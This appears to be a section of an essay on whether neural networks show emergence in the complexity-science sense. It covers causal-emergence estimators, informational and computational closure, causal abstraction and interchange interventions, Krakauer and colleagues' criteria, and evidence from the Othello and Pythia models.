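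In large systems, Ψ tends to be negative even when emergence is present. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to double-counting. Suppose ten birds fly in formation, and each bird's heading gives the same bit of information about where the flock will go. The formula subtracts that bit ten times and gives 1 − 10 = −9. The simplest correction adds back the nine extra copies, which brings Ψ to zero. Finer corrections account for information that smaller groups share, but they take more computing. With these corrections, Sas and colleagues detected emergence in simulated and real flocking.

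Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, used a corrected version of Ψ on a neural network with 500 fixed, randomly connected units and a small trained layer that summarises their activity. The correction covered only information shared by pairs of units, so Ψ stayed negative throughout and they could interpret only its changes. Ψ fell for about 10 epochs and then rose, reaching half of its eventual gain by around epoch 40. The rise disappeared when they scrambled the order of the training targets, so it seems to reflect learning how the data changes over time.

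They also measured whether networks with different settings arrived at the same summary, on a scale where 1 means the summary keeps no detectable trace of the settings. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with half the change complete by epoch 8. The networks became alike well before their summaries became better at predicting themselves. This is a useful way to follow learning, but the test can't return a clear positive result for 500 units, so it is not yet suitable for a language model with many thousands of activations per token.

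### Closure, and how to pass it trivially

A computer program behaves the same way on different machines, and a programmer doesn't have to know what the transistors are doing. In *Software in the natural world* (2024), Rosas and colleagues ask when a natural system has a macro level that works like software in this way. A macro level has *informational closure* if its own past predicts its future as well as the full micro details would. It has *causal closure* if an intervention on it has the same effect regardless of which micro-level changes implement the intervention.

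*Computational closure* concerns how each level produces its future. For each level, a method developed by James Crutchfield and colleagues groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions and records how each new event moves the system from one group to another. The result is the smallest machine that predicts that level. The macro level is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-graining of the micro level's machine, meaning that it leaves out detail but follows the same computation.

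The description with A and B passes, because knowing which of the three merged states the system is in doesn't help predict whether it will next be in A or B. The three-state example from the critique of Hoel fails, because knowing whether the system is in state 1 or state 2 improves the forecast.

But a macro description can pass trivially. If an observer merges every state into one, the forecast "the system will be in some state" is always correct, and no micro detail can improve it. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* therefore also requires the macro description to be better in some property the researcher specifies. In its example, two networks with 450 nodes are each reduced to nine communities. Three measures of how well connected the nodes are all rose in one network and fell in the other, so the amount of merging doesn't determine the result. The drawback of this requirement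 is that emergence becomes relative to the chosen property.

Effective information also excludes the trivial case, since a system with one state has zero bits of it. Closure excludes the faulty merger that scored higher on effective information. The two tests work better together than separately, which is a good argument for the revised version of Hoel's theory.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study neural networks usually rely on *causal abstraction*. They propose a simple high-level model of what a network computes, specify which activations correspond to each of the model's variables, and check whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding activations.

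Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that a group of its neurons holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 2, 3 and 4 and then on 5, 6 and 1, and copies the group's activations from the second run into the first. If the proposal is right, the first run should now give 11 + 4 = 15. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and the share of swaps that produce the predicted output is a common measure of success.

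A perfect score on interchange interventions doesn't establish the abstraction. They check only the final output, so other variables in the high-level model could be wrong. The explanation may also omit neurons that matter. A *faithfulness* test checks for such omissions by disturbing everything the explanation leaves out and seeing whether anything relevant changes. This is the network version of testing whether the macro variables screen off the rest.

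*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with known correct explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, an old microprocessor and a small transformer built to run a known program. The researchers paired the correct explanations with deliberately broken ones. Interchange interventions detected the hidden flaws in two of six further experiments, while a new measure that combines interventions on several variables with a faithfulness test detected all six. The new measure needed no more than about 30 interventions on most systems, but rare errors require more. If an explanation is wrong for one input in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 random trials for a 95% chance of encountering the error at least once.

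The result favours causal measures partly by design, because the benchmark defines a valid explanation as one that survives interventions, and some of the flaws appear only under intervention. The result is more informative about the differences between causal measures, where the faithfulness test clearly helped. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't rule out contrived mappings from activations to high-level variables. A complicated enough mapping can do much of the computation itself and make a false explanation pass. The nonlinear probes of the Othello network raised the same worry.

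### Why a jump is not enough

Krakauer and colleagues say that emergence typically involves at least some of five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation that needs a new description |
| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently |
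| Novel bases | The system finds new building blocks for representing regularities |
| Generalisation | Abilities that arise from one task help with different ones |

A jump in a benchmark score resembles criticality, but criticality also requires a new organisation, which the score doesn't show. An experimenter studying a physical phase transition typically varies a single quantity, such as temperature, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent weights with an enormous body of human writing. Krakauer and colleagues also point out that an ordinary program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, and that nobody describes the resulting jump in performance as emergence.

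They are equally sceptical of *double descent* as evidence of emergence. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, but ordinary linear regression can do the same. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In image networks, the peak in the error coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights, and performance then improved, which links performance to a reorganisation inside the network.

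Their other main distinction concerns where a system's structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour through their interactions. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every weight separately, so a skill may exist simply because training put it there. This explanation becomes stronger the more completely text already describes the world, since a model could copy the description piece by piece without finding a simpler one.

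The distinction raises the standard of evidence but can't exclude trained networks altogether. Krakauer and colleagues accept flocking, filters in the visual system and a type of neural memory as knowledge-in emergence. In each case, scientists can state both a local mechanism and the larger pattern it produces. For language models, they consider sudden improvements, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal models of the world. They find the evidence for all three provocative, especially the last, but incomplete. Nobody has conclusively shown that the abilities are new, general and independent of memorised examples.

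That verdict seems right for large language models. Among smaller networks, the one that adds numbers modulo 113 comes closest to passing. Its five waves are a compressed description in a new basis, and they work on unseen problems. But requiring "at least some" of five conditions is a loose standard, and this network performs only one task.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it can't use one of its methods as an analogy for another or adapt it to a new kind of problem. "More is different" may describe a capability, but they reserve "intelligence" for solving many problems with few ideas and little effort, which they summarize as "less is more". Physicists, for instance, have reused the inverse-square law for gravity, electricity and sound.

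One of their examples is learning from instruction. Monkeys and people can both learn arbitrary associations by trial and error, and their brains come to represent the hidden context behind them. People can also form that representation within minutes of hearing an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has shown this in a language model. Models do change their behaviour as soon as they read an instruction, so the question is whether the instruction creates a new internal structure or only elicits an existing one.

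The mathematical results of 2026 bear on this distinction less than one might expect. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, which is equivalent to one agent working without a break for a century. This is an extraordinary capability, but Krakauer and colleagues already expected models to exceed people at many tasks, and they accept that brute force can solve problems that also have elegant solutions.

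Such proofs weaken the comparison with calculators, because a calculator can't find an argument that nobody has given it. They may also contain economical ideas, but judging that would require examining the proofs and deciding whether to count the computation used in search and training. Krakauer and colleagues offer no scale for this. Human mathematics also takes a lot of work if one counts everyone who has worked on a problem, so the results don't settle the question of intelligence in this sense.

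### The case for emergence

Havlík thinks the disputes over scoring, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss the point. Each neuron follows a simple rule that engineers fully understand, yet a network trained on pictures learns to recognise cats it has never seen. No single neuron or layer has this ability, which is spread across the weights and depends on how the neurons interact. Havlík calls this "creation without understanding" and compares it to emergent phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology, where we also understand the parts better than the whole.

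This is a good argument that the ability belongs to the whole network, but it doesn't show that the network has a useful macro description. A program that scrambles passwords is also nonlinear, highly sensitive to its input and dependent on many simple steps working together, yet its designers build it so that no simpler description predicts the output. Havlík's features are therefore compatible with emergence as complexity science uses the term, but not sufficient for it. The modular addition network is also a counterexample to the idea that nobody can derive a network's behaviour from its parts, since researchers worked out its method from the weights.

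A language model easily meets McKenzie's criterion of novelty. McKenzie sets a stricter condition for separate levels of reality, which are well defined only if they have closure. McKenzie also argues that the key to understanding many complex systems is an intermediate scale, where new units form and interact only weakly. Circuits could be such units in a neural network. If so, researchers should be able to describe each circuit without tracing the rest of the network, but the many overlapping rules in language models make this difficult.

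### Two findings put to the tests

The Othello network's internal board and the attention patterns that Pythia models learn abruptly are useful to compare because their strengths are almost opposite.

| Test | Othello board | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Macro variables predict behaviour | Yes, 64 squares determine the legal moves | Only for particular prompts |
| Interventions have the expected effect | Yes, with few errors | Yes, between neighbouring checkpoints |
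| Macro variables screen off the rest | Not established | Not established |
| The description carries over to new cases | Yes, even to impossible positions | Weakly |
| Effective information rises | Unknown | Unknown |
| The change is abrupt | Not part of the claim | Yes |

The evidence that the Othello network uses its internal representation of the board is stronger than Krakauer and colleagues suggest when they call it weak. When researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions that no legal game can reach. Their other reservation, that the network relies on a bag of heuristics, is about how it works out the board, not whether it uses one.

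The main gap in the evidence is whether the network's representation of the board screens off the rest of its activity. The network sometimes gets the legal moves right before it has the full position, so it probably has other routes to an answer. A faithfulness test would hold the represented board fixed while disturbing the rest of the network's activity. Closure over time is also doubtful. In the game, a position and a move determine the next position, but the network uses the whole list of moves at every turn instead of updating a stored board. An edit to the represented board after one move might therefore disappear at the next.

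Effective information would be hard even to define here. A board of 64 squares, each with three possible states, has about 3 × 10³⁰ combinations, most of which can't occur in a game. Giving every combination equal probability would mainly test the network on impossible boards.

The attention patterns show the clearer jump. Copying them from one checkpoint into the previous one gave good causal evidence about what changed. But the important heads varied considerably between prompts, and a macro variable that has to be chosen again for each prompt makes a weak effective theory. The artificial parity task is a better test because the right pattern is known in advance. For the language models, a stronger experiment would be to choose the heads on one set of prompts, copy their patterns on another, and then disturb the remaining heads to see whether the ability survives.
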